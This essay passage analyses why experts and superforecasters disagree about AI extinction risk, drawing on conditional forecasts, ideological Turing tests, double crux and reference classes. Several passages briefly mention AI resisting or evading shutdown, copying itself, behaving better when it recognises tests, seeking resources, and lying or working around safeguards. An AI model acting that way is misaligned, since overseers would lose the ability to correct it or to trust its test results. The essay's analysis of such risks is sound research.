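People who still disagree after assuming the same event may have pictured different versions of it, so their disagreement doesn't show that facts can't settle the matter. Asked about an AI that resists being shut down, a worried person may picture one that defeats a powerful government, while a skeptic pictures one that meets the wording only on a technicality. The METR question also leaves room for different interpretations. An AI might avoid deactivation by renting servers from several companies, or by breaking into a secure computing centre.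 James, a skeptic, thought evaluators might report abilities that only barely met the criteria, and that their report would lead people to improve safety measures. Two people who picture different reports could disagree about P(U|C) and still react identically to any particular report.

An even clearer example comes from the conditional trees study, which asked what people would think if, by 2070, no AI system had both general abilities comparable to a human's and good evidence of alignment. The experts' estimates of extinction risk would rise 1.5-fold on average, while the superforecasters' would fall by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took this to mean that nobody had built a system that capable. The experts may have imagined a capable system that wasn't aligned. Both reactions make sense, and neither depends on how bad someone thinks extinction would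 be.

People who assume an event also have to decide what else would be different. If the US passes strict AI laws, the laws may make catastrophe less likely, but their passage may also be a sign that something frightening has happened. Most participants in the 2023 debate seem to have considered everything they could infer about the world from the event. A person who became more worried after assuming new laws would not necessarily think the laws were harmful.

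The probability of an event multiplied by the risk if it happens, P(C) × P(U|C), can't be larger than the overall risk, P(U). A skeptic who puts the overall risk at 0.1% and would raise it to 20% after some event can give that event at most a 0.5% chance. If the same skeptic gives an event a 20% chance, then P(U|C) can be at most 0.5%. So when skeptics consider an event reasonably likely, the test will almost inevitably find that the groups disagree about its consequences. The skeptics' answers follow from their low starting estimates, so we learn little from them about why those estimates are low.

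For the same reason, a skeptic who *expects* only a small change of mind could still have a large one. The skeptics expected to learn almost nothing from the METR question because they thought the finding was so unlikely. Replacing their probabilities for the finding with the concerned group's, while keeping their reactions to it the same, makes their median value of information about 120 times higher. If the concerned group is right about what AI will be able to do by 2030, the skeptics should expect to change their minds much more than they currently do.

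The LessWrong forum post *all forecasting is conditional forecasting* describes the 2023 method as asking many conditional questions about the same outcome, and adds that people who disagree often see the world differently. The choice of questions also limits the test, because someone may be unable to express the main reason for their estimate as a yes-or-no question that will resolve by 2030. For example, a skeptic who thinks that long theoretical arguments usually fail may have no particular event in mind that would prove this view wrong.

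Some of the answers were also unreliable. Rosenberg and colleagues discarded 13 forecasts, about 2%, because they were logically incoherent. For example, someone who puts the risk at 1% can't also give an event a 20% chance and say the risk would be 10% if it happened, because those two figures imply a risk of at least 2%. In the study's published data and code (the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*), the same person's overall estimate can differ between questions because people revised their estimates along the way. Yael's was 22.9% for the METR question and 17.5% for one about robots.

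Participants' answers could change substantially when they had more time to think. One question asked them to assume two AI-caused disasters, the second worse than the first. When the concerned participants spent about ten minutes on it, their median estimate of the risk after such disasters was 37%. When they spent about an hour, it was 17%, which was lower than their estimate before assuming any disaster. Their individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. The two groups' estimates were closest in relative terms on this question, so their closest agreement depends on an answer that changed direction when the concerned participants spent longer on it.

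Forecasts of the events themselves could be just as unstable. In a ten-minute question, the skeptics' median probability that the US would adopt at least four of twelve proposed AI policies was 15%. In an hour-long version, their median was 50%, even though the condition was stricter, requiring at least five of the same policies. The concerned group's median fell from 65% to 36%. The ten-minute version looked like one of the strongest divergent cruxes, but the longer one had almost no effect on the expected disagreement.

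Values may still have played a part, since hopes and fears could influence how a person pictures an ambiguous event. The concerned group's median estimate would fall from 25% to 2% if someone found a theoretical solution to the alignment problem, so its members weren't determined to stay worried whatever happened. But they gave this only a 5% chance and would choose the experts who decided whether it had happened, so saying they would change their minds committed them to little.

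People may also not know how events will change their risk estimates. The concerned participants generally expected new AI policies to make little difference to theirs, yet policy responses to AI were among the reasons they gave for lowering their estimates during the debate.

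## Ideological Turing tests and double crux: is the disagreement a misunderstanding?

Two people who assume the same future event will happen may picture different versions of it. They may also misunderstand each other's arguments, and then a clearer conversation could bring their estimates together even if their values differ. An *ideological Turing test* checks whether people can state an opponent's view well enough that it passes for the opponent's own. In *double crux*, two people look for one question whose answer would change both their minds.

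### Posing as an opponent

The economist Paul Krugman once told an interviewer that liberals can explain what conservatives think, but that conservatives can't do the same for liberals. Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist, replied on Econlib (2011) that this would be easy to check. He proposed joining a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians, and whoever fooled more voters would have shown the better understanding. Caplan called this an ideological Turing test, after Alan Turing's test of whether a computer can pass for a human in conversation.

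The test works only if the judges don't know who is pretending. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), a libertarian who had written out the liberal case in response to Caplan's challenge reported that more readers thought the attempt failed than succeeded. But those readers knew that a libertarian had written it and were on their guard. Judges may also reward *shibboleths*, the stock phrases by which a group recognises its members. A contributor to a forum discussion of *The Ideological Turing Test* warned that these may be easier to copy than the group's best arguments.

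*The Ideological Turing Test* (Brand, Brady and Stafford, 2025) reports a controlled version of the test with 600 people from opposite sides of three British controversies. Each person wrote three reasons for their own position and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people rated the reasons from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) without knowing who had written them. An imitation met the *absolute* standard if someone who held the view rated it 6 or 7. It met the *relative* standard if that rating was at least the average for genuine reasons, rounded to a whole number.

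| Writers | Posing as | Met absolute standard | Met relative standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans | Non-vegans | 32% | 71% |
| Non-vegans | Vegans | 71% | 71% |
| Opponents of Covid-19 vaccines | Supporters | 54% | 54% |
| Supporters of Covid-19 vaccines | Opponents | 49% | 54% |
| Brexit supporters | Brexit opponents | 46% | 64% |
| Brexit opponents | Brexit supporters | 44% | 66% |

Vegans seem to understand non-vegans badly by the absolute standard, but non-vegans rated even each other's reasons only 4.49 on average. A vegan's imitation therefore met the relative standard if a non-vegan neither agreed nor disagreed with it. Brand and colleagues leave open whether pass rates of 54–71% are good or bad. That depends on how often genuine reasons meet the same standard, since many of them must fall below their own average. The researchers also made passing easier by rewriting the reasons in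 the first person and cutting insults that some writers had aimed at the people they were imitating.

People who often read about the topic or discussed it with opponents were no more likely to pass. So years of work on AI risk may not make someone good at describing the case against it.

Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* had 902 Americans write at least 100 words on why they were a Democrat or a Republican, half of them pretending to belong to the other party. Another 746 people guessed which statements were real, for a bonus, and did no better than chance, even on statements from their own party. Strong partisans imitated the other side as well as moderates did. A statistical model could tell the fake statements from the real ones about 70% of the time, so there were differences that the human guessers missed.

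Readers in this study couldn't question the writers, as they could have in Caplan's chat room, and most Americans hear both parties' arguments constantly. Readers might have spotted many more impostors if they could have questioned them for an hour, or if the impostors had been less familiar with the arguments. The results still suggest that people can disagree bitterly while knowing quite well what the other side thinks.

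### How the two sides summarised each other in 2023

After the eight-week debate about AI risk, Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the three best arguments on each side. They grouped the answers under headings, paraphrased in this table.

| Points towards | Argument | Skeptics listed it | Concerned group listed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | Many things would all have to go wrong | Yes | Yes |
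| Lower risk | Killing everyone is hard | Yes | Yes |
| Lower risk | The case for danger is mostly theoretical | Yes | Yes |
| Lower risk | Humans can probably control AI | Yes | Yes |
| Lower risk | Little evidence suggests that AIs will want to harm many people | Yes | No |
| Lower risk | 2100 is too soon | Yes | No |
| Higher risk | Past frequencies are a poor guide to a technology like this | Yes | Yes |
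| Higher risk | AI is progressing fast | Yes | Yes |
| Higher risk | AIs with almost any aim may seek resources and survival | Yes | Yes |
| Higher risk | Alignment is hard | Yes | Yes |
| Higher risk | Developers have incentives to be careless | Yes | Yes |
| Higher risk | Many things would all have to go right | No | Yes |
| Higher risk | Powerful, poorly understood technology is inherently risky | Yes | No |
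| Higher risk | Extreme dangers call for caution even if they are unlikely | Yes | Rarely |

The skeptics captured five of the concerned group's six arguments, and the concerned group captured four of the skeptics' six. One of the two they left out, that 2100 is too soon, concerns the groups' clearest disagreement, which was about timing. (Two concerned participants came close by mentioning doubts about explosive economic growth.)

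In the last row of the table, the skeptics thought one of the best arguments for concern was precautionary, meaning that it gives a reason to act even if the probability is small, rather than a reason to think it is large. The concerned group mostly defended its estimates with claims about how AI works and how companies behave. Some skeptics may therefore have seen the disagreement as one about values, specifically how much risk to tolerate, while their opponents saw it as one about facts.

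Some participants imitated their opponents' tone as well as their arguments. Blake, a skeptic, complained about the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness" while arguing as a member of the concerned group. Yael, from the concerned group, gave both sides the same form of argument, with the skeptics saying that extinction requires many things to happen together and the concerned group saying that survival does. Both sides can understand these arguments and still disagree about which outcome will happen by default.

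The test was not blind, because the organisers judged the summaries themselves, knowing each writer's position, and had already sorted the answers into similar-sounding groups. Participants had also spent two months reading each other's posts, so they could repeat an argument from memory without being able to defend it. To make the test blind, the organisers could have mixed skeptics' imitations with genuine statements from concerned participants and asked other concerned experts to rate them, as Brand and colleagues did.

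The organisers asked participants how satisfied they were with the other group, but not whether they felt understood. Seven of the 11 skeptics and six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied or very satisfied. One skeptic and three concerned participants were dissatisfied.

The summaries make a crude misunderstanding unlikely. The skeptics didn't think the concerned group was worried about robots that hate people, and the concerned group didn't think the skeptics were unaware of alignment. Either group could still have misjudged how strong an argument was, or which argument mattered most to the other side.

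Caplan argued that a position is less likely to be right if people can explain it correctly and still reject it. But in 2023 each side could explain the other's position and still rejected it, so Caplan's rule counts against both positions and doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

### Looking for a double crux

The double crux procedure comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. Two people who disagree about a claim, A, look for another claim, B, that they also disagree about. B must be a crux for both, meaning that either would change their mind about A if they changed their mind about B. In CFAR's example, A is that schoolchildren should wear uniforms, and B is that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge each other by their clothes.

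The procedure has five steps:

1. Find a disagreement. It can be a difference in confidence, such as 60% against 90%.
2. Make it concrete by defining terms and choosing a specific case, preferably one about what to do.
3. Look for double cruxes. Each person lists their own cruxes alone and then compares lists, or both suggest claims together and say what would make them stop believing each one.
4. Test the candidate by imagining that B is true and then that it is false, and noticing whether this really changes your view of A.
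5. Repeat, looking for a crux of B if B is still too vague to check.

In *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, Sabien defines success as both people accepting the same if-then statements, even if they still disagree about the original claim. For example, they might agree that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying, and shouldn't if they don't. Sabien adds that nobody has formally studied the method.

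Suppose Nora and Hugo disagree about how far to trust AI companies' safety tests. They pick a concrete case, a new system that has passed its company's tests, and Nora thinks the company should release it while Hugo doesn't. One of Nora's cruxes is that the system will behave in ordinary use as it did in the tests. One of Hugo's is that it recognises tests and behaves better during them. Nora would oppose the release if she learned that the system misbehaves when nobody seems to be testing it, and Hugo would accept the release if he learned that it doesn't. They can now investigate this factual question by comparing the system's behaviour in obvious tests with its behaviour in tests that look like ordinary work.

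Now suppose Nora and Hugo agree on the facts about another system. Releasing it this year instead of next would save 100,000 lives through faster medical research, but would add a 1 in 100,000 chance of human extinction. Nora counts only the eight billion people alive today, so she puts the average loss from the added risk at 80,000 lives and favours the release. Hugo gives equal weight to people who would never be born if humanity went extinct. If there would be 100 billion of them, the average loss is 1.08 million lives, so he wants to wait. Each would switch sides if they adopted the other's view on whether to count future people.

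Nora and Hugo's double crux is how much an unborn person should count. The method has located their disagreement but can't resolve it, because this is a question of value that no experiment can settle. CFAR recommends double crux to people who believe that almost every well-defined question has a clear-cut answer, and it prefers cruxes that rest on observable facts rather than principles.

Real searches can also end somewhere between these two cases. *Gleanings from Double Crux on "The Craft is Not The Community"* (2017) describes a blogger's disagreement with a friend, John, about whether their community's projects for improving people's thinking were working. John thought the projects were making progress, while the blogger wanted to see results before agreeing, though not necessarily peer-reviewed ones. Better evidence might settle this, but the two may also have different standards of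 evidence.

A reported crux may not be the real one, because the fourth step relies on people predicting their own reactions. In the 2023 debate, these predictions could change greatly when participants had more time to think. Someone may also name a factual crux because it sounds more respectable than a fear or a loyalty, then find another reason for their view once the facts are known.

### Beliefs that have no crux

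The main objection to double crux is that many beliefs don't depend on any single claim. *Contra double crux* (Lewis, 2017) argues that double cruxes are rare on topics where reasonable people differ. A belief may rest on many considerations, and two people may weigh the same consideration very differently. They may also agree that an argument points towards danger and disagree only about how strongly.

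Nora and Hugo could be in this position. Their odds differ by a factor of 208. Eight independent considerations could produce that gap if each made Hugo's odds about 1.95 times higher than Nora's. If Hugo persuaded her on one of them, her estimate would rise from 0.12% to about 0.23%. If he persuaded her on four, it would rise to only 1.7%. None of the eight would be a crux, even if all of them were purely factual questions.

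CFAR partly concedes the point, saying that if each person has something like eight "co-cruxes", any five of which are sufficient, they should say so and carry on. Lewis thinks good philosophers do better without the method. They tend to discuss whichever consideration seems most likely to change someone's confidence, even if it matters to only one of them, and move on when the discussion stops being productive.

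Many considerations can also depend on one background assumption. You may have dozens of reasons to think that a dropped ball accelerates at 9.8 metres per second squared, but they would all become irrelevant if you learned that you were on the Moon. Someone's views on the job market, regulation and the chance of controlling AI could all depend on how fast they expect AI to improve. But in the 2023 debate, no single question due to resolve by 2030 had this much influence on most people's estimates.

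We can therefore infer little about the cause of a disagreement from a failed search for a crux. Nora and Hugo may have failed to find one because they want different things, started with different priors, ran out of time, or base their estimates on years of experience that neither can put into words.

### What public debates have found

Some of the best-known people on different sides of the AI debate have looked for their cruxes in public. In late 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky held written conversations with two other AI safety researchers, Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky and Ngo discussed whether an AI able to solve very hard problems would have to pursue goals in a dangerous way. Yudkowsky and Christiano mainly discussed how fast AI would advance. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy visibly before it far surpassed humans, while Yudkowsky expected a more abrupt leap.

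Both questions are factual, but Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding near-term events that their theories predicted differently. They eventually found one, which was whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. When AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, the result favoured Yudkowsky by a likelihood ratio of about two, which is too little evidence to settle much.

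In April 2025, two widely read publications set out opposing views of AI's future. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will transform the world within a decade, with progress accelerating sharply once AI automates AI research. *AI as Normal Technology* predicts gradual change, as with earlier technologies. That November, members of both teams published a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They agreed that alignment is unsolved and that AI should not control critical systems on its own. They also agreed that developers should be open about their work and accept independent audits, and that nobody should let AI improve itself unmonitored.

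Their main disagreement is about what AI will be able to do. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* gives the *AI 2027* side's prediction that within two to ten years AI will start improving itself in a loop, after which the other side's arguments about its limits will no longer apply. This looks like a factual crux, but the paper also says that "the strongest response we can offer their claims is our entire corpus". The two groups may disagree on one question and still each base their answer on hundreds of pages of smaller arguments, as Lewis's objection would predict. The other side also doubts that mutual understanding comes easily. A guide on its newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, has a section headed "It is hard to understand one worldview when you're committed to another".

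Self-improvement was also the main crux in a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted on 27 November 2026 between Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. According to Patel's summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil traced the difference to the *software-only singularity*, the idea that AIs could keep finding much better ways to use a fixed supply of computer chips and data, and so fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil said the same question explained the disagreement with Christiano, who had told Patel earlier that month, in *Paul Christiano* (2026), that there was a one in three chance of AI able to overthrow the government arriving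 within a year if nobody slowed down.

The odds implied by 20% and 50% differ by a factor of four. Both debaters thought either probability was high enough to require a serious plan. They also thought the United States should stop antagonising China if a treaty might be necessary. Patel had expected a debate and was surprised by how much they agreed.

The conversation also began with a misunderstanding. Patel introduced Kokotajlo as someone who thinks AI will probably kill us all within a few years. Kokotajlo replied that he actually thinks humans will probably lose control to misaligned AIs unless AI companies slow down substantially. Patel, a well-informed host, had turned a conditional forecast about losing control into an unconditional one about extinction. Someone who heard only the introduction would have overestimated how much the two guests disagreed.

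These exchanges suggest that factual disagreements are real and important, at least among people willing to write or talk together. They don't rule out a role for values, since nobody measured the debaters' values and people who refuse to take part may disagree for other reasons.

Kokotajlo and Erdil's other important crux was how well AIs that vastly outnumber and outthink us would treat us, and how much we can learn about that from today's AIs. Patel describes current AIs as mostly "pretty nice". Two people can agree with him but disagree about the likelihood ratio, if one thinks this niceness is strong evidence about far more powerful systems and the other thinks it is almost no evidence. Watching more of today's AIs behave well may not resolve that disagreement.

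## Priors, reference classes and standards of evidence: neither plainly values nor plainly evidence

Many of the disagreements in the 2023 debate were about how much a piece of evidence shows. Rosenberg and colleagues, under their fourth hypothesis, traced many of them to differences that go beyond AI, such as which arguments to trust and which past events resemble the one in question. These differences don't fit neatly under values or evidence, because they don't concern what anyone wants for humanity and no fact available in 2023 would have settled them.

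### Which claim is extraordinary?

Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but each thought the other was making the extraordinary claim and expected it to supply the proof. The skeptics thought it extraordinary to say that AI will kill everyone, since humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group thought it extraordinary to say that humans will keep surviving alongside something more intelligent than they are.

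The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, because new technologies take a long time to develop and spread, and because people react to dangers as they appear. They also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Blake told an opponent that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory", at least when the theory lacks a firm basis such as mathematics. One of Blake's examples was Y2K, the fear that computers everywhere would fail at the start of 2000.

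The concerned group started from what humans did to less intelligent species, such as the many large mammals that died out when people reached new continents. They thought AI would change the world too radically for past frequencies to help much, so forecasters had to reason from how the technology works. Wesley, one of the group, didn't think the argument was long or convoluted. It was that people are trying to build something powerful enough to kill everyone if it wanted to, and they don't know how to control what it would want.

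Each group knew its own approach could fail. The concerned participants knew that people have often predicted upheaval from technologies that turned out to matter little, and the skeptics knew that big changes sometimes come quickly. Stella, from the concerned group, said one of the skeptics' best arguments was that long lines of reasoning about vague concepts such as "intelligence" are often wrong.

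The groups also trusted different people. In their conditional forecasts, the skeptics gave more weight to superforecasters changing their minds, while the concerned group gave more weight to alignment researchers changing theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues say they don't know where these habits of trust come from, but suggest a mixture of knowledge about AI, professional training, personality and social incentives. Of these, only knowledge about AI is clearly a matter of evidence.

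### Five steps to catastrophe or five steps to survival

Teshi, a concerned participant, noticed that skeptics tended to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned participants tended to list the things that must go right. Teshi called the skeptics' approach *default-success*, because humanity survives unless everything on the list happens, and the other approach *default-failure*. Three skeptics said their main disagreement with the concerned group was over the long chain of things that must go wrong.

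An estimate of AI risk can depend heavily on whether it starts from what catastrophe requires or from what survival requires. Suppose one person thinks catastrophe requires five independent steps, each with a 50% chance. Its probability is then 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Suppose another thinks survival requires five independent steps, each with an 80% chance. The probability of survival is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%, which leaves a 67% chance of catastrophe. Neither person has made an extreme judgment about any single step, and the second is fairly optimistic about each one.

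Both answers assume the steps are independent, which they probably aren't. Suppose all five steps to catastrophe depend on how capable AI becomes. If it becomes extremely capable, each step has a 90% chance, and if it doesn't, each has a 10% chance. If the two cases are equally likely, each step still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of all five is half of 0.9⁵ plus half of 0.1⁵, or about 30%. The five steps to survival could also share a cause, such as how competently governments respond. If each has a 99% chance under competent governments and a 61% chance under incompetent ones, the average is still 80%, but the chance of catastrophe falls to 48%.

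| Framing | Independent steps | Steps with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe needs five steps at 50% each | 3% | 30% |
| Survival needs five steps at 80% each | 67% | 48% |

So a large part of the gap between the two framings could come from an arithmetic mistake that both sides make. Another possible mistake is to split a step in two without raising the probabilities. Someone who turns five steps into ten and keeps 50% for each gets 0.1%, which is close to Nora's estimate. If each new step is half of an old one, its probability should be about 71%, so that the two together still have a 50% chance.

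Bates's main point in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* is that averages mislead when the uncertainty in a chain of conditional probabilities spans several orders of magnitude. Suppose you think the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The average is 2.8%, although three of the four possibilities are 1% or less. Bates's best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6%, but Bates prefers to say that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. That describes the uncertainty better than an average does, but someone weighing expected losses, as in the weather forecasters' rule, still needs the average.

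Neither framing is irrational. A careful person would try both and adjust their estimates until the probabilities of catastrophe and survival added up to 100%. They would still need a view about what happens if nobody makes a special effort to prevent or cause a catastrophe. That is a question about the world, but people mostly answer it by choosing something to compare AI with.

### Why evidence doesn't choose the comparison

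Suppose an insurer wants to estimate the chance that a 60-year-old who smokes and runs marathons will die within a year. The death rate is, say, 2% among smokers of that age and 0.4% among marathon runners. Very few people are both, so the insurer has no reliable rate for the combination. A *reference class* is the set of past cases used to set a starting probability, and the two reasonable classes here lead to estimates that differ by a factor of five. More data on smokers would make the 2% more precise but wouldn't show whether it is the right figure for this person.

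Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of the reference class problem affect all the main interpretations of probability, though people often treat it as a problem only for those who define probabilities as frequencies. His argument also covers probabilities understood as personal degrees of belief. Someone who calls 20% a purely personal credence must still decide which similarities to rely on when forming it.

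An insurer can at least learn which reference classes work by checking which groupings best predict deaths among thousands of customers. The participants in 2023 compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, earlier scares about technology, economic growth after past inventions, and the extinctions that followed the arrival of humans. None of these classes is wrong, but AI can cause human extinction at most once, so no later cases can show which class predicts best.

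Even people who agree to compare AI's effect on humans with humans' effect on less intelligent species can choose different species. The concerned group pointed to large mammals, while Blake pointed to cockroaches. People kill cockroaches at home, but Blake thought nobody would bother to hunt down every last one. Whether humans are a danger to less intelligent species therefore depends on which species you count, and nobody knows whether people would be more like mammoths or cockroaches to a powerful AI.

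The problem also appears when people count possibilities instead of past cases. Skeptics argued that an AI could have any of an enormous range of goals, few of which involve killing humans. One skeptic, Gus, put the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction at 15% and thought some other skeptics would consider that high. Concerned participants replied that most goals require resources, and that humans use those resources and might get in the way. The two groups could accept the same list of goals and still disagree about how many are dangerous, because the skeptics sorted AIs by their ultimate goals and the concerned participants sorted them by what they would do to achieve those goals.

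Recent data don't avoid the problem. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal considers extrapolating from the number of deaths AI has caused so far. There have been too few deaths to establish a good trend, and any trend would probably imply a very low risk of extinction. But that trend would describe current AI, whereas people are worried about AI that doesn't exist yet.

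One response is to give some weight to several reference classes. Suppose one class is the roughly 3,000 centuries that humans have survived. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened gives a risk of 1 in 3,002, or about 0.03%, per century. Suppose a second class, in which a more intelligent species arrives, gives a risk of 50%. Someone who puts 10% of their weight on the second class gets an overall risk of about 5%. Reaching Nora's 0.12% would require a weight of about 0.2% on that class, and reaching Hugo's 20% would require about 40%.

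Wesley made a similar point in the 2023 debate, saying that conflicting reference classes should cast doubt on extremely confident starting points. This seems to me a problem for the lowest estimates, which require near-certainty about a choice of reference class that nobody can check. But a skeptic could reply that anyone can invent an alarming reference class, and that giving each one 10% of the weight would make people worry about many things that never happen.

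### The dispute over which evidence to admit

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are on the *AI as Normal Technology* side of the debate, think governments shouldn't rely on any of these numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can persuade a doubter in only three ways, and that none works for extinction from AI.

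A forecaster can estimate a probability from past cases, as car insurers do. An insurer's choice of data might change the estimate by 20%, which is tolerable. But no past case resembles the development of superintelligent AI or the loss of control over it. A forecaster can also deduce the probability from a trusted model. This works for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones happen and how much damage they do. AI has no comparable theory. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider these researchers' assumptions far weaker than those about asteroids, and the estimates don't cover the loss of control.

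That leaves personal judgment, which a forecaster might support with a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that in the 2022 tournament, the top quarter of AI experts gave at least a 12% chance of extinction by 2100, while the bottom quarter of superforecasters gave a figure close to zero, at least 100 times lower. They also argue that past scores can't show who is right about rare events. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. If they forecast separate sets of events with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better under the logarithmic scoring rule.

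That figure depends heavily on the setup. In it, only one event in a hundred is rare enough to distinguish the forecasters, and luck on the other 99 obscures the difference. If both forecast the same events, and every event had a true probability below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. So skill at forecasting rare events is measurable in principle, but to apply the result to AI, someone would have to choose a thousand rare events that resemble an AI catastrophe, which is the reference class problem again.

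Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion rests on politics as well as statistics. They don't object to academic forecasting of AI risk, but they think a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their view, anyone who wants to restrict AI must therefore justify a high estimate of the risk, while people who oppose restrictions don't have to justify a low one. A reader commented that the uncertainty applies to their own claims too, and asked how they can say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. They favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asked whether policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk were high.

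Ajeya Cotra is much more worried about AI than they are but partly agrees with them. *Science and speculation* (Cotra, 2026) compares science with a court, which excludes rumours and impressions of a defendant's character even when they are good evidence. Scientists are similarly strict about which arguments they admit, so they reach the truth more slowly than an ideal reasoner would, but they establish facts firmly enough that people with very different priors can accept them. Cotra thinks that if policymakers relaxed these rules, the result would more likely be vaccine bans and other harmful policies than careful AI regulation.

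Excluding weak evidence can lead to large errors. In 1896, Svante Arrhenius estimated how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, about 80 years before scientists reached anything like a consensus. Suppose Nora finds 20 independent hints of an AI catastrophe, each twice as likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Together they have a likelihood ratio of about a million, which would raise her probability of catastrophe from 0.12% to 99.9%. A rule that admits only findings with a ratio of 20 or more would exclude all of them. The rule exists because real hints are rarely independent and people tend to collect the ones that suit them.

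Cotra thinks that such strict rules have "a serious chance of getting us killed" when applied to AI, because AI changes faster than scientists can study it. In 2025 the testing organisation METR published a randomised trial in which AI tools from early that year made software developers slightly slower. When METR tried to study tools from late 2025, the experiment broke down because developers were so reluctant to work without AI that they dropped out or changed the tasks they worked on. Cotra still hopes for a scientific consensus strong enough to justify serious technical standards, because rapid progress has also given researchers new things to test, such as AI agents that lie, cheat and work around safeguards.

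In this dispute, "standard of evidence" can refer to two separate questions: what a person should believe, and what a government may act on. Cotra and the essay give similar answers to the second question but very different estimates of the risk. Someone who heard Cotra defend strict standards of evidence for policy could easily mistake this for doubt about the danger.

Forecasters could also be clearer about what they are reporting. CSET proposes giving a *Belief* and a *Plausibility* instead of a single probability. Belief is how much probability the evidence supports, and Plausibility is the most it leaves open. For the die with the stars, these are 1/6 and 4/6. Nora and Hugo might agree on a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 30%. If so, much of their disagreement would be about which end of the range to report when asked for one number.

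### Is a standard of evidence a value?

The philosopher William James argued in 1896 that seeking truth and avoiding error are separate aims. You can avoid all error by believing nothing, but then you'll never learn anything, and if you try to learn more, you'll sometimes be wrong. Richard Pettigrew's book *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* (2022) builds on this idea, and Babic (2025) quotes James at the start of a review of the book.

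For yes-or-no beliefs, suppose you give a true belief a value of *R*, a false one a value of −*W*, and having no belief a value of zero. Believing a claim that has probability *p* is then worthwhile if *p* × *R* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*, which means *p* must be greater than *W*/(*R* + *W*). That threshold is 50% for someone who thinks error is as bad as truth is good, and it rises to 80% if they think error is four times as bad.

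Here *R* and *W* measure only how much a person cares about being right. Philosophers call such concerns *epistemic values* and distinguish them from moral, political and personal ones. They differ from the values in inductive risk, where the seriousness of an error depends on its practical consequences. For example, a person could be very afraid of holding false beliefs about ancient pottery, even though such mistakes harm nobody.

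Pettigrew extends James's idea from beliefs to credences, arguing that rationality usually permits a wide range of credences in response to the same evidence. According to Schwarz's summary in *Pettigrew on epistemic risk and the demands of rationality*, Pettigrew holds that different rational priors reflect different attitudes to epistemic risk, meaning the risk of being inaccurate.

A simplified example, using a decision rule from the economist Leonid Hurwicz, shows how this could work. Suppose you have no evidence about whether an event will happen and must choose a credence, *x*. As in the scoring rule described earlier, your penalty will be (1 − *x*)² if it happens and *x*² if it doesn't. If you care only about the worst case, you should choose 50%, which guarantees a penalty of 0.25. If you give a weight of 0.8 to the case in which your credence turns out more accurate and 0.2 to the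 other, a credence of 20% has a weighted penalty of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, the lowest possible. A credence of 80% has the same weighted penalty.

So a taste for epistemic risk can explain why people start with confident priors, but not why one person is confident of safety and another of danger. In this example, Nora's 0.12% would also be a much bolder choice than Hugo's 20%, although skeptics usually regard low estimates as cautious. A skeptic could answer that catastrophe requires five steps, which can turn out in 32 ways. Someone who wants to limit the worst penalty should then spread their credence evenly over all 32, which gives catastrophe a probability of about 3%. The same caution therefore leads to 50% or 3%, depending on how someone divides the possibilities.

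### Two categories or three?

A defender of the simple division into values and evidence could say that standards of evidence can themselves be tested against evidence. Researchers could collect old theoretical predictions about technology and count how many came true. The tournament's resolved questions already provide a little such evidence, since AI experts did better than superforecasters on AI progress. Evidence could also move the skeptics, whose median estimate would rise tenfold if evaluators found that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. On this view, people with different standards still disagree about evidence, but indirectly, and will come to agree more slowly than people who merely lack some facts.

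A third category could also excuse wishful thinking if we treat every stated difference in standards as honest. People can reject an unwelcome conclusion by calling the argument for it speculative, or defend a welcome one by saying that past frequencies don't apply.

The main argument for a third category is that there is only limited evidence about which standards to use. Anyone who counts old predictions must first decide which ones resemble the case for AI risk, and a skeptic and a concerned expert would choose differently. If Pettigrew is right that more than one prior is rational, evidence may be unable to settle the matter even in principle. Yet calling the remaining disagreement one of values would wrongly suggest that Nora cares less about human survival than Hugo does.

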